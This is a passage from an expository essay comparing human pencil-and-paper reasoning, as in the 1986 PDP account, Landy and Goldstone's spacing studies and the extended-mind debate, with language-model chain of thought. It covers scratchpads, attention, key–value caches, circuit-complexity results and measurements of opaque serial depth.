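The cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins (1995) makes a sharper version of Smolensky's remark about computers. In *Cognition in the Wild*, he studied how teams navigate naval ships with charts and instruments, and he objects to looking for all the knowledge behind such work inside individuals. In the last chapter, he argues that classical AI arose from mistaking a model of a person working with symbols for a model of thought. Alan Turing had based his model of computation on a person calculating with pencil and paper. Later researchers kept the symbols and the rules, dropped the person and the paper, and put the resulting machine inside the head. Hutchins later called this a "fundamental category error" in *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*.

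If he is right, the 1986 proposal would lead us to expect symbolic programs to succeed at logic and arithmetic, because it holds that rules approximately describe the whole sequence of written steps. Their success doesn't show how the brain produces each step.

Two years before Hutchins's book, Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, answered a related group of critics, who held that people act by responding directly to their surroundings, with little need for internal plans or symbols. Simon was a founder of the symbolic approach, and he and Vera argued that even quick, practical action depends on internal symbols. On their view, when a road curves left, the driver's brain has to turn the light on the retina into a symbol for "curve to the left", which then has to set off a symbol for "turn left", though the driver need not be aware of either step.

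Vera and Simon make the same point about Pengi, a program that plays a video game in which bees chase a penguin. Its makers had denied that it used symbols in the traditional sense, because its label "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me" could apply to any bee. Vera and Simon reply that the label is a perfectly good symbol because it stands for whichever bee is chasing the penguin.

In another of the critics' cases, a dieter needs three quarters of half a cup of cottage cheese. Instead of working out three eighths, the dieter measures half a cup, spreads it into a circle and cuts away a quarter. The critics took such cases as evidence that practical reasoning does not depend on formal knowledge. Vera and Simon reply that knowing what to do with the cheese may be symbolic too, even if it isn't the arithmetic taught at school. They also accept that people get most of their knowledge from other people,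 but say that a model of someone solving a problem can usually take that knowledge as given. Clancey, another researcher in the dispute, replies that supporters of the situated view had never denied that symbolic models help us understand people.

The driving example is a convincing argument that something inside the driver has to stand for the curve. But Vera and Simon count any pattern as a symbol if it stands for something and the system can compare it with other patterns, and they allow that the activation of a nerve cell could be one. By that definition, a settled state of the room network might also be a symbol. The PDP group could accept this, since their objection was to explicit rules. The definition also doesn't help answer Hutchins's question of which parts of a calculation are in the head and which are on the page. To answer it, researchers need to change the page while keeping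 the problem the same.

### When equations look wrong

According to the usual classical account, someone reading an equation first turns it into a string of characters and then applies the rules of algebra to the string. The string doesn't record the size of the gaps between characters. If people instead reason by seeing patterns on the page, spacing should affect their reasoning even though it has no mathematical meaning.

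Landy and Goldstone (2007), in *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?*, asked undergraduates to judge whether equations were valid, that is, true for any values of the letters. Here is an equation of the type they used, spaced in two ways:

```
a  +  b×c  +  d   =   c  +  d×a  +  b
a+b  ×  c+d   =   c+d  ×  a+b
```

The equation isn't valid. If a, b, c and d are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the left side is 11 and the right side is 9, because multiplication comes before addition. Someone who added first would read it as (a + b) × (c + d) = (c + d) × (a + b), which is always true. The spacing in the first line supports the correct order, and the spacing in the second supports the wrong one. For comparison, the researchers included equations whose validity doesn't depend on which operation goes first, such as a + b × c + d = d + c × b + a.

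Each student judged 240 such equations, with 60 others mixed in, and was told after each answer whether it was right. The analysis covered 44 students, after the researchers dropped seven who scored under 60% on evenly spaced equations. Where the order of operations mattered, accuracy was 93.7% with helpful spacing and about 55% with misleading spacing, not much better than guessing. Where it didn't matter, spacing made a difference of only 2 percentage points. So misleading spacing changed which operation people treated as coming first, rather than just making the equations harder to read. Of the 44 students, 43 did worse with misleading spacing.

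The students knew the rule, since the instructions had reminded them of it. Constant feedback helped, but a gap of 14 points remained at the end of the session. In other experiments, Landy and Goldstone drew ovals around parts of the equation, made some terms look alike, or put neighbouring letters of the alphabet, such as p and q, on either side of a plus or multiplication sign. The letters had a smaller effect, but 36 of 65 students did better when the neighbouring letters were multiplied, and 14 did worse.

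Other researchers have had mixed results. *Spatial biases in arithmetic*, a preregistered experiment in which 201 adults each worked out 200 sums, found the same pattern. A few participants were nearly always right when the spacing helped and nearly always wrong when it misled them. But an online experiment with college students, published in 2023, found that spacing had no effect on overall accuracy or typical response time. The effect may depend on the task or on how exaggerated the spacing is.

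These experiments are the best evidence for the 1986 proposal as an account of people. In algebra, which is about as formal as human reasoning gets, the look of the page affects which step people take, as we would expect if they see the step instead of deriving it. The experiments don't show that people reason only in this way. Most students got most of the evenly spaced equations right, and something let them resist misleading gaps part of the time. Landy and Goldstone think that a classical model could accommodate the results if it worked with visual groups as well as single characters. That change would bring the model somewhat closer to what Rumelhart and his co-authors proposed.

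### Puzzles that enforce their own rules

Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, changed the surroundings in another way. Eighteen students solved three versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move three objects of different sizes between three places. Only one object may move at a time, and it has to be the largest both in the place it leaves and in the place it goes to.

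| Objects | Rules to memorise | Rules the objects enforce | Games in which the smallest object reached its goal first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oranges on plates | 3 | 0 | 11 of 18 |
| Rings on poles | 2 | 1 | 10 of 18 |
| Stacked cups of coffee | 1 | 2 | 16 of 18 |

With oranges, the students had to remember all the rules. Rings on a pole can only come off from the top, so the students didn't need to remember which one they could move. Full cups add another constraint, because a small cup on top of a larger one would spill the coffee. The students took longest with the oranges and were quickest with the cups, although the difference between cups and rings was not statistically reliable. They sometimes broke rules they had memorised, but never rules built into the objects.

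The formal problem was the same in every version, so a theory that describes only its abstract structure can't explain why one version was harder. Zhang and Norman suggest that checking rules by looking leaves more memory free for planning. The cups may also have helped people find the strategy of getting the smallest object to its goal first, which makes the rest easy. People did this most often with the cups.

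The experiment with cups of coffee supports the general claim that the environment can take over part of a reasoner's work. It is weaker evidence about written symbols, because nobody had to read the cups and because marks on paper rarely prevent a wrong move. A wrong move with the cups could spill coffee, but the page doesn't stop anyone from writing the wrong digit under a column of figures.

*Distributed cognition, representation, and affordance* (Zhang and Patel, 2006) divides written multiplication in the same way. Memory supplies the times tables, the procedure and the meanings of the digits, while the page supplies the shapes of the digits and the positions of the partial products.

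### Is the paper part of the mind?

If a written calculation needs both memory and the page, is the page part of the thinking or just something the thinker uses? The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that the page can be part of the thinking, using long multiplication with pen and paper as one example. They proposed that if we would call a process part of a person's thinking when it happens inside the head, we should also call it that when it happens outside.

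Clark and Chalmers's best-known case is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to go to the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, which someone else would remember. Because he always has the notebook with him and trusts it without hesitation, they say he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) that being closely connected to a thinking system doesn't make something part of it. Marks on paper mean something only because people have agreed on what they mean, but in their view thoughts don't depend on such agreement. They also point out that notebooks lack the peculiarities of human memory, such as the tendency to remember the first and last items of a list better than the middle ones. Adams and Aizawa accept that a mind could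 in principle extend beyond the body, but they don't think it extends into ordinary pencils and notebooks.

The reply shows that Otto's notebook is a very different kind of memory from a brain's. But this difference may not be decisive, because Clark and Chalmers care about the role the notebook plays in what Otto does. Part of the disagreement is about which similarities should count, and an experiment can't settle that.

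The 1986 proposal doesn't depend on where we draw the boundary. It concerns what a person's brain does between one mark and the next, and how the marks help it. People who disagree about the boundary can still agree that spacing changed the students' answers, that the cups prevented errors, and on how to test the proposal further, for example by taking the page away halfway through a sum and seeing which results are lost. The choice of boundary matters more when something gets better at reasoning and we want to say what improved.

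## Does a language model's chain of thought work the same way?

A language model working through a long sum writes a digit, reads the text again with that digit in it, and writes the next one. *Schemata and Sequential Thought*, the 1986 chapter, describes people doing something very similar with pencil and paper.

*Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, an essay published 40 years after the chapter, restates the passage about 343 × 822 and argues that AI systems now do mathematics in much the same way. On this view, a network finds the next step by recognising patterns, and can use equations, programs and proof checkers as tools along the way. The essay's author is probably Andrew Lampinen, a DeepMind researcher whose comments on the subject appear in The Decoder's *AI Math Olympiad wins revive the debate over symbols*.

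The essay cites two DeepMind systems that attempted International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The 2024 system reasoned in Lean, a formal language for proofs, and reached silver-medal level. The 2025 system reasoned in ordinary language and reached gold. But a year of other progress separates the two, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from dropping Lean. According to a footnote, the original connectionists might not agree with the essay.

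The essay does not go through the loop part by part. Each part does have a counterpart in a language model, though some are much closer than others:

| Part of the loop | Person with paper, in the 1986 account | Language model with a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the next step | A network settles into a stable state | One forward pass through a fixed series of layers |
| Keeping earlier results | Paper | Context |
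| Writing | The hand makes a mark anywhere on the page | A program picks a token and adds it to the end of the text |
| Reading | The eyes look at part of the page | Attention draws on any token in the context |
| Goal | A pattern of activity in the network | Usually a request at the start of the context |
| Memory between steps | Some, such as a product not yet written down | Normally only what the model can compute from the text |
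| Learning | Worked examples and practice at school | Training on text, often followed by practice with rewards |

### How models came to write out their steps

Around 2021, language models could write simple programs but had trouble adding numbers of more than three digits. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, put this down partly to making the model produce its answer in one forward pass. They trained models to write out the steps of school addition first, in a stretch of text they called a scratchpad. In their format, 38 + 47 looks like this:

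```
3 8 + 4 7 , C: 0
3 + 4 , 5 C: 1
, 8 5 C: 0
0 8 5
```

The number after "C" is the carry. By the second line the model has added 8 and 7, which leaves a 5 in the answer, a carry of 1, and the digits 3 and 4 still to add.

The researchers trained models of various sizes on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad learned to add, while even the largest model without one did not. On nine- and ten-digit numbers, which were longer than any in the training data, the models without a scratchpad failed completely, while larger models with one did better than smaller ones.

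This method needs a large set of written-out solutions. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect without further training. They put eight worked examples in the prompt, each with its steps in plain English, and the model then wrote out steps for a new problem. On a set of school word problems, this more than doubled the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights. The technique only helped models with about 100 billion weights or more, because smaller ones wrote fluent steps that made no sense. Replacing the steps with a row of dots did not help, and neither did putting the steps after the answer.

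Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, then made long written reasoning standard. OpenAI's o1 showed in 2024 how well this could work, but OpenAI published neither the training method nor the model's full reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek published much more about its R1 model in January 2025. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey that has since been updated, reports that DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and for keeping to a set format. A program could check the answers by matching them to known answers or by running code. DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no human-annotated reasoning to imitate at this stage.

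R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training, and it began to reconsider what it had written, often after a word such as "wait". Its responses also mixed languages and were hard to read. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek dealt with this in R1 by alternating reinforcement learning with training on selected examples.

### One pass instead of settling

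A forward pass, unlike settling, ends after a fixed number of layers whether or not the activity has become stable, so a comma gets as many layers as the hardest digit in a sum. A single pass can still contain more than one step of reasoning. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on questions like "What is the capital of the country that Kyoto is in?" The experiments suggest that early layers identify the linking item, here Japan, and later layers use it to find the answer. Some errors arise because the model identifies the linking item too late, when few layers remain to use it. Researchers could correct such errors by putting the late result back into an earlier layer and rerunning the rest of the pass. In a settling network, a late result can influence the other units without this intervention.

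This difference only slightly weakens the comparison as an account of the loop. Dallaway's arithmetic network also chose each action in one pass, and it still completed a 64-step multiplication. The difference matters more for the 1986 claim about what happens in people's brains between one mark and the next.

### Looking back at the text

People read a page by moving their eyes, whereas a language model uses attention. In each layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value for every token. The query works like a search term, the key like an index entry, and the value like the information filed under that entry. The model compares the newest token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, and draws most on the values of the tokens whose keys match best. Each attention head does one such search, and a layer usually has many heads.

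Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, worked out how attention can carry a procedure from one written step to the next. In one of their tasks, a small model reads a string of 0s and 1s and has to find whether the number of 1s is odd. It writes a running answer after each item, 1 for odd and 0 for even. For the string 1 0 1 1, the finished text is:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
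|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | end mark | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the model has written as far as position 7 and needs the third running answer:

1. A head in the first layer finds the end mark, at position 5.
2. The network works out which item comes next from the two positions: 7 − 5 + 1 = 3.
3. A head in the second layer fetches item 3, which is a 1.
4. The previous running answer, also a 1, is the newest token, so the network already has it.
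5. The network combines the two 1s and writes 0, because the count is now even.

The researchers call this arrangement an iteration head. In the original circuit, the heads look up the end mark and the next input item, while the earlier result comes in directly as the latest token. Pan and colleagues instead describe iteration heads as looking back at the model's own earlier tokens.

Two-layer models with one head per layer learned this arrangement from examples, with strings of up to 32 items. Blocking either head from looking where it normally looked reduced accuracy to near chance. A model that had learned to copy strings reached 100% accuracy on the odd-or-even task within 20 rounds of retraining only the part that combines the two digits. The model had evidently learned where to look separately from what to write.

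The heads attended to the same positions whatever digits the string contained. This is a learned version of the sensitivity to structure that Bechtel and Abrahamsen's reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn requires. Fodor and Pylyshyn might answer that the network merely implements a classical procedure, and that would be a fair description for this task.

In larger models, the heads are less clearly divided by function. Dutta and colleagues, in *How to think step-by-step* (2024), looked for the heads that Llama-2, a full-size language model, used for different parts of a reasoning problem, and found three sets that overlapped considerably. Even the small models sometimes learned other arrangements, so the iteration head is one way for a network to read back its steps, but not necessarily the usual one.

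Attention has an advantage over eyes because it can reach any token in the context in a single pass, whereas Dallaway's network needed separate steps to move from one digit to another. But people can reread an old line and see it differently in light of what they have found since. In the usual design, a token's key and value depend only on that token and the text before it, so later text can't change them. The model can use the old line for a new purpose or write it out again, but it can't reread the original in light of later text.

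R1 does something similar to rereading, but by writing more text. Marjanović and colleagues found that after R1 reached a first solution, it typically checked that solution or tried the problem another way, often several times. Many of these attempts repeated earlier reasoning, and accuracy fell when the chains became too long for the problem.

### Writing only at the end

Someone doing a sum on paper can write a carry above a column or cross out a digit, but a language model can normally only add tokens to the end of the text. The scratchpad format copies the unfinished part of the problem forward. In the scratchpad for 38 + 47, the 3 and the 4 appear on the first line and again on the second, while on paper you would leave them in place and look one column to the left.

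Where a person would write a symbol by hand, a program chooses one token using the probabilities from the forward pass. This choice discards the other probabilities, but Nye and colleagues expected fewer small errors to build up, because each step would start from a definite symbol rather than a slightly inaccurate pattern of activity. A digit written on paper has the same advantage, though if the digit is wrong, later steps start from a mistake.

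The model has no body and no separate perception of what it has written. When it writes a 6, it gets exactly the same token back, whereas a person has to recognise the 6 they wrote a minute ago and might mistake it for a 0. Even a model that accepts images receives its own chain of thought as tokens, so the spacing that misled Landy and Goldstone's students can mislead a model only by changing its tokens. Nye and colleagues put spaces between the digits to make sure each digit was its own token.

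A model that only writes a chain of thought also has very little of the ability to manipulate its environment that was so important in the 1986 account. It can add to its text, but any other effect it has on the world depends on the programs around it.

### Does the model remember anything besides the text?

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare a language model to someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory of it every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. They write the process like this:

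Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

Here Sₖ is the text after k steps, M is the model and ⊕ means "add to the end". The model computes each new token only from the current text, apart from some randomness in choosing the token. The researchers object to the word "scratchpad" because people use a scratchpad to supplement their memory, whereas the text is all that lasts from one of the model's steps to the next.

In practice, the program stores the keys and values of every earlier token as well as the text, so that it doesn't have to compute them again for each new token. This store is called a key–value cache. According to *Beyond Speedup* (2026), the cache makes the work for each new token grow in proportion to the text's length instead of with the square of the length. For a text of 1,000 tokens, that reduces the comparisons in each layer from about a million to about a thousand.

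Later steps therefore read stored activations, which can contain more information than the words do. For example, while processing a comma, the network might compute something about the sentence so far and use it when processing later tokens.

Levy and colleagues can still say that the text carries everything, because the model can recompute everything in the cache from the text. *Back from the Future* (2026) relies on the same fact when it describes the queries, keys and values as functions of the preceding text. If you delete the cache, move the text to another computer and run the same weights on it, you get the same probabilities for the next token, apart from rounding errors. But if a person loses their memory halfway through a multiplication, rereading the page won't bring back the product they were about to write down.

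In this ordinary case, it is reasonable to call the text external. It sits outside the network, a person or another program can read or change it, and together with the weights it determines what the model can do next. The cached activations are internal by comparison. *LightThinker++* (2026), a paper on compressing a model's reasoning, observes that such memory works only for the model that made it. Another model can continue from the text but must compute its own activations.

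The ordinary case no longer covers every system. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a block of reasoning, summarise it, and continue without access to the block. The model computes the summary's keys and values while it can still read the block, and the program keeps those keys and values after removing the block.

To test whether this mattered, the researchers recomputed the keys and values from the question and the summaries alone. The words stayed the same, but accuracy on 30 competition problems fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. The model had never been trained with recomputed keys and values, which may explain part of the drop.

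A second experiment gives more direct evidence. The researchers hid a random five-digit number in a block and trained a separate small network to read it from the stored activations of the summary, whose text had nothing to do with the number. For two models of different sizes, the small network got 65% and 71% of the digits right, where guessing would give 10%. It still got 27% and 23% right from the next summary, which the model wrote after the block was gone.

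In these models the remaining text isn't a complete record, because rebuilding the cache would also require the deleted blocks. *Cache Engineering for Agents* (2026) lets a model change which stored activations it can use without changing the text, so two runs with identical text could continue differently. The cache then becomes a memory separate from the text, more like the activity that Dallaway's network fed back into itself than like a sheet of paper.

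### School and training

Like children, language models learn notations that people have already invented. Cabannes and colleagues point out that the text and computer code used for training contain many examples of multistep reasoning. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, likewise note that such networks typically learn from data that symbolic systems generated. Wei and colleagues' eight examples can hardly have taught PaLM arithmetic, so PaLM must have relied mostly on what it had already learned from text.

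But the starting points are very different. The 1986 proposal starts from perception and action, and the child in Hughes's study could add lollipops before understanding "two and one more" without them. A language model that learns only from text starts with symbols that people have already connected to things like lollipops. Its success therefore doesn't show whether the abilities that people share with other animals would be enough.

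Reinforcement learning looks more like practicing school problems with an answer key but no teacher to show the working. R1-Zero learned this way which kinds of written steps tended to lead to correct answers. But it started from a model already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which included plenty of human reasoning.

ABAI's *Reasoning Machines and Mediational Theory* (2026), a post from an association of behaviour analysts, goes further and argues that when people solve a problem, each step both rewards the step before and prompts the next, and that reasoning models replicate this process. Each step a model writes does prompt the next, because every new token changes the input for the next pass. But the weights of a model in use stay fixed while it writes, so no step can strengthen the one before. During R1-Zero's training, when the weights did change, the main reward depended on the final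 answer.

### Paper or inner speech?

The 1986 chapter also describes a loop that doesn't use paper, in which a single network produces sentences and reacts to them. A chain of thought is in one way closer to this loop than to the long multiplication, because the same network writes and reads the text, with no hand or eye in between. The philosopher Cameron Buckner suggests in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* that language models could play some of the roles of inner speech within a larger system. The text would then be outside the model but inside the system, so whether we call it external depends on which of the two we mean.

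Paper is still the better comparison for how a chain of thought stores results, because a model that has written a result such as 686 can read it back exactly while it remains in the context.

Both arrangements write a step, read it back and write the next. This loop runs without a separate component that applies rules, although parts of the network may come to work much like one. A language model has no close match for settling, the movable hand and eye, or the origin of the skill in seeing and handling things. If a model's answers really depend on what it writes, language models show that the loop can support formal reasoning, which was only a suggestion in 1986. Evidence on whether people's brains produce each step in a similar way still has to come from people.

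## What does writing let a network do that one pass cannot?

A language model runs a full forward pass for every token it writes, so a long chain of thought takes a lot of computation. Theorists have shown that writing one lets a model solve some problems that a single pass cannot, though part of their case rests on unproved conjectures. Their theorems also concern inputs of unlimited length, not the ones people give to models.

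Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of attention layers. Designers choose the number of layers before training. Each layer can do many calculations at once, but a calculation that needs the result of another usually has to happen in a later layer. Pan and colleagues describe a small transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues trained to find paths through a branching tree. It worked backwards from the goal, climbing one level per layer and following several branches in parallel. Where this wasn't enough, it used a rule of thumb based on looking one step ahead.

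A written token goes back in at the first layer, so the next pass can start from a result that took the previous pass all its layers to reach.

### Five objects and a list of swaps

Five objects stand in a row in the order A B C D E, and a model reads a list of instructions for swapping them. If it writes the running order after each swap, the work looks like this:

| Step | Positions to swap | Order written down |
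|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 | 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | C E B D A |
| 4 | 3 and 4 | C E D B A |
| 5 | 2 and 5 | C A D B E |
| 6 | 1 and 4 | B A D C E |

Each row depends only on the row above it and one instruction, so the thousandth swap takes no more reasoning than the first. The model can continue until its context is full.

In a single pass, following the swaps in order would take at least one layer per swap, so a long enough list would need more layers than any given model has. A network could finish faster by merging swaps, because two swaps in a row amount to one rearrangement. Swaps 1 and 2 together, for instance, put the second object of any row first, followed by the fifth, third, fourth and first. The network could merge swaps 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6 at the same time, and then merge the results. Each round roughly halves the number of rearrangements,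 so six swaps take three rounds, 1,000 take ten and a million take twenty.

The number of rounds still grows with the list, so for a long enough list this method also needs more layers than any given network has. But a network that did one round per layer could handle a million swaps with 20 layers. If a model with dozens of layers fails on a list of 30 swaps, it probably has enough layers but never learned the fast method.

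Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on a version of this problem in which each instruction could rearrange all five objects. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed at about 20%, the rate expected from guessing one of five numbers. Models that wrote out the updated order as they went solved the problem.

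Written steps also give a model more to learn from during training, which alone might have explained the difference. To test this, a third group of models was trained to predict the same intermediate results but could not read back its earlier predictions. These models did not solve the problem well either, so the benefit came from reading the results back.

The same happened with repeated squaring, where the model keeps only the remainder after dividing by a prime. If it starts from 2 and the prime is 11, the results are 4, 5, 3, 9 and 4. A single-layer transformer can do this perfectly if it writes each result, while models that didn't write struggled to learn it. Writing mattered less for adding up numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 7, which a network can do largely in parallel. On this task, shallow models that only predicted the intermediate results did well on lists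 of moderate length, though writing still helped on long ones.

### What no setting of the weights can do

An experiment can't exclude the possibility that some other setting of the weights would have worked. To cover every setting at once, theorists compare transformers with circuits. A circuit here is a collection of simple gates that take in 0s and 1s and put out a 0 or a 1. Its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output, which is also how long the calculation takes if everything that can happen at once does. Four classes of problem matter for the results:

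- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, whatever the length of the input. The gates compute AND, OR and NOT, and each can take any number of inputs.
- TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which put out a 1 if at least half of their inputs are 1. With these, a circuit can count.
- NC¹ allows only gates with one or two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, like the rounds of merging in the swap problem.
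- P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps, one that grows like n² or n³ with the input length n and doesn't double with every extra token.

The circuits themselves also have to be of polynomial size. Each class contains the ones listed before it.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from different amounts of writing. They let the precision of its internal numbers grow slowly with the length of the input, so that it always has enough digits to track positions. Li and colleagues mostly kept the precision fixed, which is closer to real hardware.

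| Written steps for an input of n tokens | Merrill and Sabharwal: slowly growing precision | Li and colleagues: fixed precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ | At most AC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems solvable with a working memory of about log n | Still at most AC⁰ |
| About n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including tracking the five objects | The same |
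| Polynomial in n | Exactly P | All of P and somewhat more |

A few written steps add little because a parallel machine can check every sequence the model might have written. For an input of 1,000 tokens, log n is about ten, and ten yes-or-no tokens can form only 1,024 sequences. A circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the consistent one. With 1,000 such tokens, the number of possible sequences has 302 digits, which is far too many to check this way.

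For an input of n tokens, a model can check whether one point in a network leads to another in about n² steps, by following connections and noting where it has been. With no limit on writing, a transformer can carry out any computation that a computer can, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field. The amount of writing can be impractical, since n³ steps for an input of 1,000 tokens would mean writing a billion tokens.

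Long multiplication, the example Rumelhart and his co-authors chose in 1986, is a borderline case. TC⁰ circuits can multiply numbers of any length, so a transformer with growing precision and enough width could in principle do it in one pass. A transformer with fixed precision could not, because anything that can multiply can also count. For example, 1011 × 1111 is 1,123,221, and the middle digit, 3, is the number of 1s in 1011. The same method works for longer strings if we put enough zeros between the digits to prevent carrying. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits can't tell whether the number of 1s is odd, so they can't multiply long numbers either.

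The theorems don't rule out computing 343 × 822 in one pass, because they don't cover numbers of one particular length. A large enough network could store every product of two three-digit numbers. Writing lets a much smaller network work out the product from what it has learned about single digits.

### How a text can serve as a computer's memory

Li and colleagues prove their result by having the model simulate a circuit one gate at a time. They number the gates so that each uses only earlier results. To write each token, the model uses attention to fetch the next gate's two inputs and the rest of the pass to combine them. The transformer therefore needs only enough layers to compute a single gate, however deep the circuit is.

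The proof stores the circuit's wiring in the signals that mark each token's position. It allows a different network for every input length, which is a generous assumption. Merrill and Sabharwal use the same weights for all lengths and have the model simulate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that moves along a tape and reads or changes one cell at a time.

A language model can only add to its text, so in this construction each token records one action, including what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To read the current cell, the model adds up the moves to get the machine's position, then finds the most recent token that wrote there. If an early token put a 6 in cell 3 and a later one put a 0 there, the model uses the 0. The model needs more space because it can't erase, but it can still compute just as much.

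The construction needs a small change to the usual design and attention that picks out the best match exactly. It also assumes suitable weights, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their proof doesn't show that training would find them.

The proofs explain why a row of dots could not replace written steps in Wei and colleagues' experiment. The dots give the model extra passes, but because every dot is the same, they cannot carry a result from one pass to the next. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Svete and Sabharwal, 2025) treats blank tokens as extra room for parallel calculations.

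Svete and Sabharwal also show that writing one token at a time can take more steps than necessary. A masked diffusion model starts with a text full of blanks and fills in several at each pass. An idealised model of this kind can solve everything that a transformer with a chain of thought can. For the swap problem, the number of passes it needs grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, because it can merge many pairs at once. In another of their examples, evaluating an arithmetic expression takes three parallel steps instead of eleven sequential ones. The idealised model's text is also a little more like paper than an ordinary chain of thought is, because the model can choose which blanks to fill first and can go back and revise.

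### Which results depend on unproved conjectures

At fixed precision, writing provably lets a transformer track objects that it cannot track in one pass. Suppose each instruction either swaps the first two objects or does nothing. The final order then shows whether the number of swaps was odd. No AC⁰ circuit family can compute this for instruction sequences of every length, so no fixed-precision transformer can track the objects in one pass.

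This argument fails if precision grows with the length of the input, because a single pass can then count. TC⁰ circuits can keep track of four objects as they are rearranged, but David Barrington showed in 1986 that any problem in NC¹ can be written as a list of rearrangements of five. If a single pass could track five objects, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most theorists don't believe they are. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) also assumes that the classes differ, but describes the question as an open problem. The weaker claim that TC⁰ differs from P is also unproven. If TC⁰ and P were equal, a single pass through a wide enough network could do everything that a polynomial number of written steps can.

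*Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, researchers could not prove strong limits even for majority circuits of depth three. The question seems to remain open, although AI systems have proved several results close to it. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that in November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP differs from VNP. This is an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP question, for circuits that add and multiply.

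An OpenAI model also proved that any circuit that checks whether n items are all different needs more than a constant times n gates. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, calls this the first bound of its kind for Boolean circuits. To separate TC⁰ from NC¹, someone would have to prove that some problem in NC¹ is too hard for fixed-depth threshold circuits of any polynomial size, even n¹⁰⁰.

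Another result from 2026 is a reason not to rely too heavily on what most theorists believe. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption since 1999 about how hard certain logic problems are, turned out to be false. OpenAI and Anthropic announced refutations in October, according to Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*. The results on transformers described here don't use that hypothesis, and Anthropic's new algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are also equal, the network that could track five objects in one pass might be just as impractical to build.

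### How deep is one pass in a real model?

In the theorems, depth is fixed but its size is unspecified. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measured this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They counted the elementary operations in the longest chain between one readable token and the next. Multiplying or adding two numbers counts as one operation. Adding 1,000 numbers counts as ten because pairs can be added at the same time, as in the merging of swaps.

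| Model | Longest chain for a text of T tokens | At the maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 × log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 × log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth, because much of the growth goes into width. Doubling the length of the text adds 20 operations to the largest model's chain, while writing 1,000 tokens raises the limit on the chain's length from 11,662 operations to about 11.7 million.

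These figures are upper bounds, because there may be a shorter way to compute the same thing and a model may not use its depth well. One step of reasoning, such as adding two digits, may take a large share of the chain, so we can't convert 11,662 operations into a number of reasoning steps.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) used a similar measure to compare open-weight models in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. The measured depth mostly tracks the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. Ordinary prompting and reinforcement learning don't change it. A model whose design stays the same can still get better at solving problems without writing, but only by fitting more useful work into the same depth.

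The result also depends on what counts as writing. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, writes a series of drafts before its final text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) estimates that its longest unreadable chain is 1.1 times as long as the corresponding ordinary model's if people can read the drafts, and 28.6 times as long if they can't.

### Where written steps help in practice

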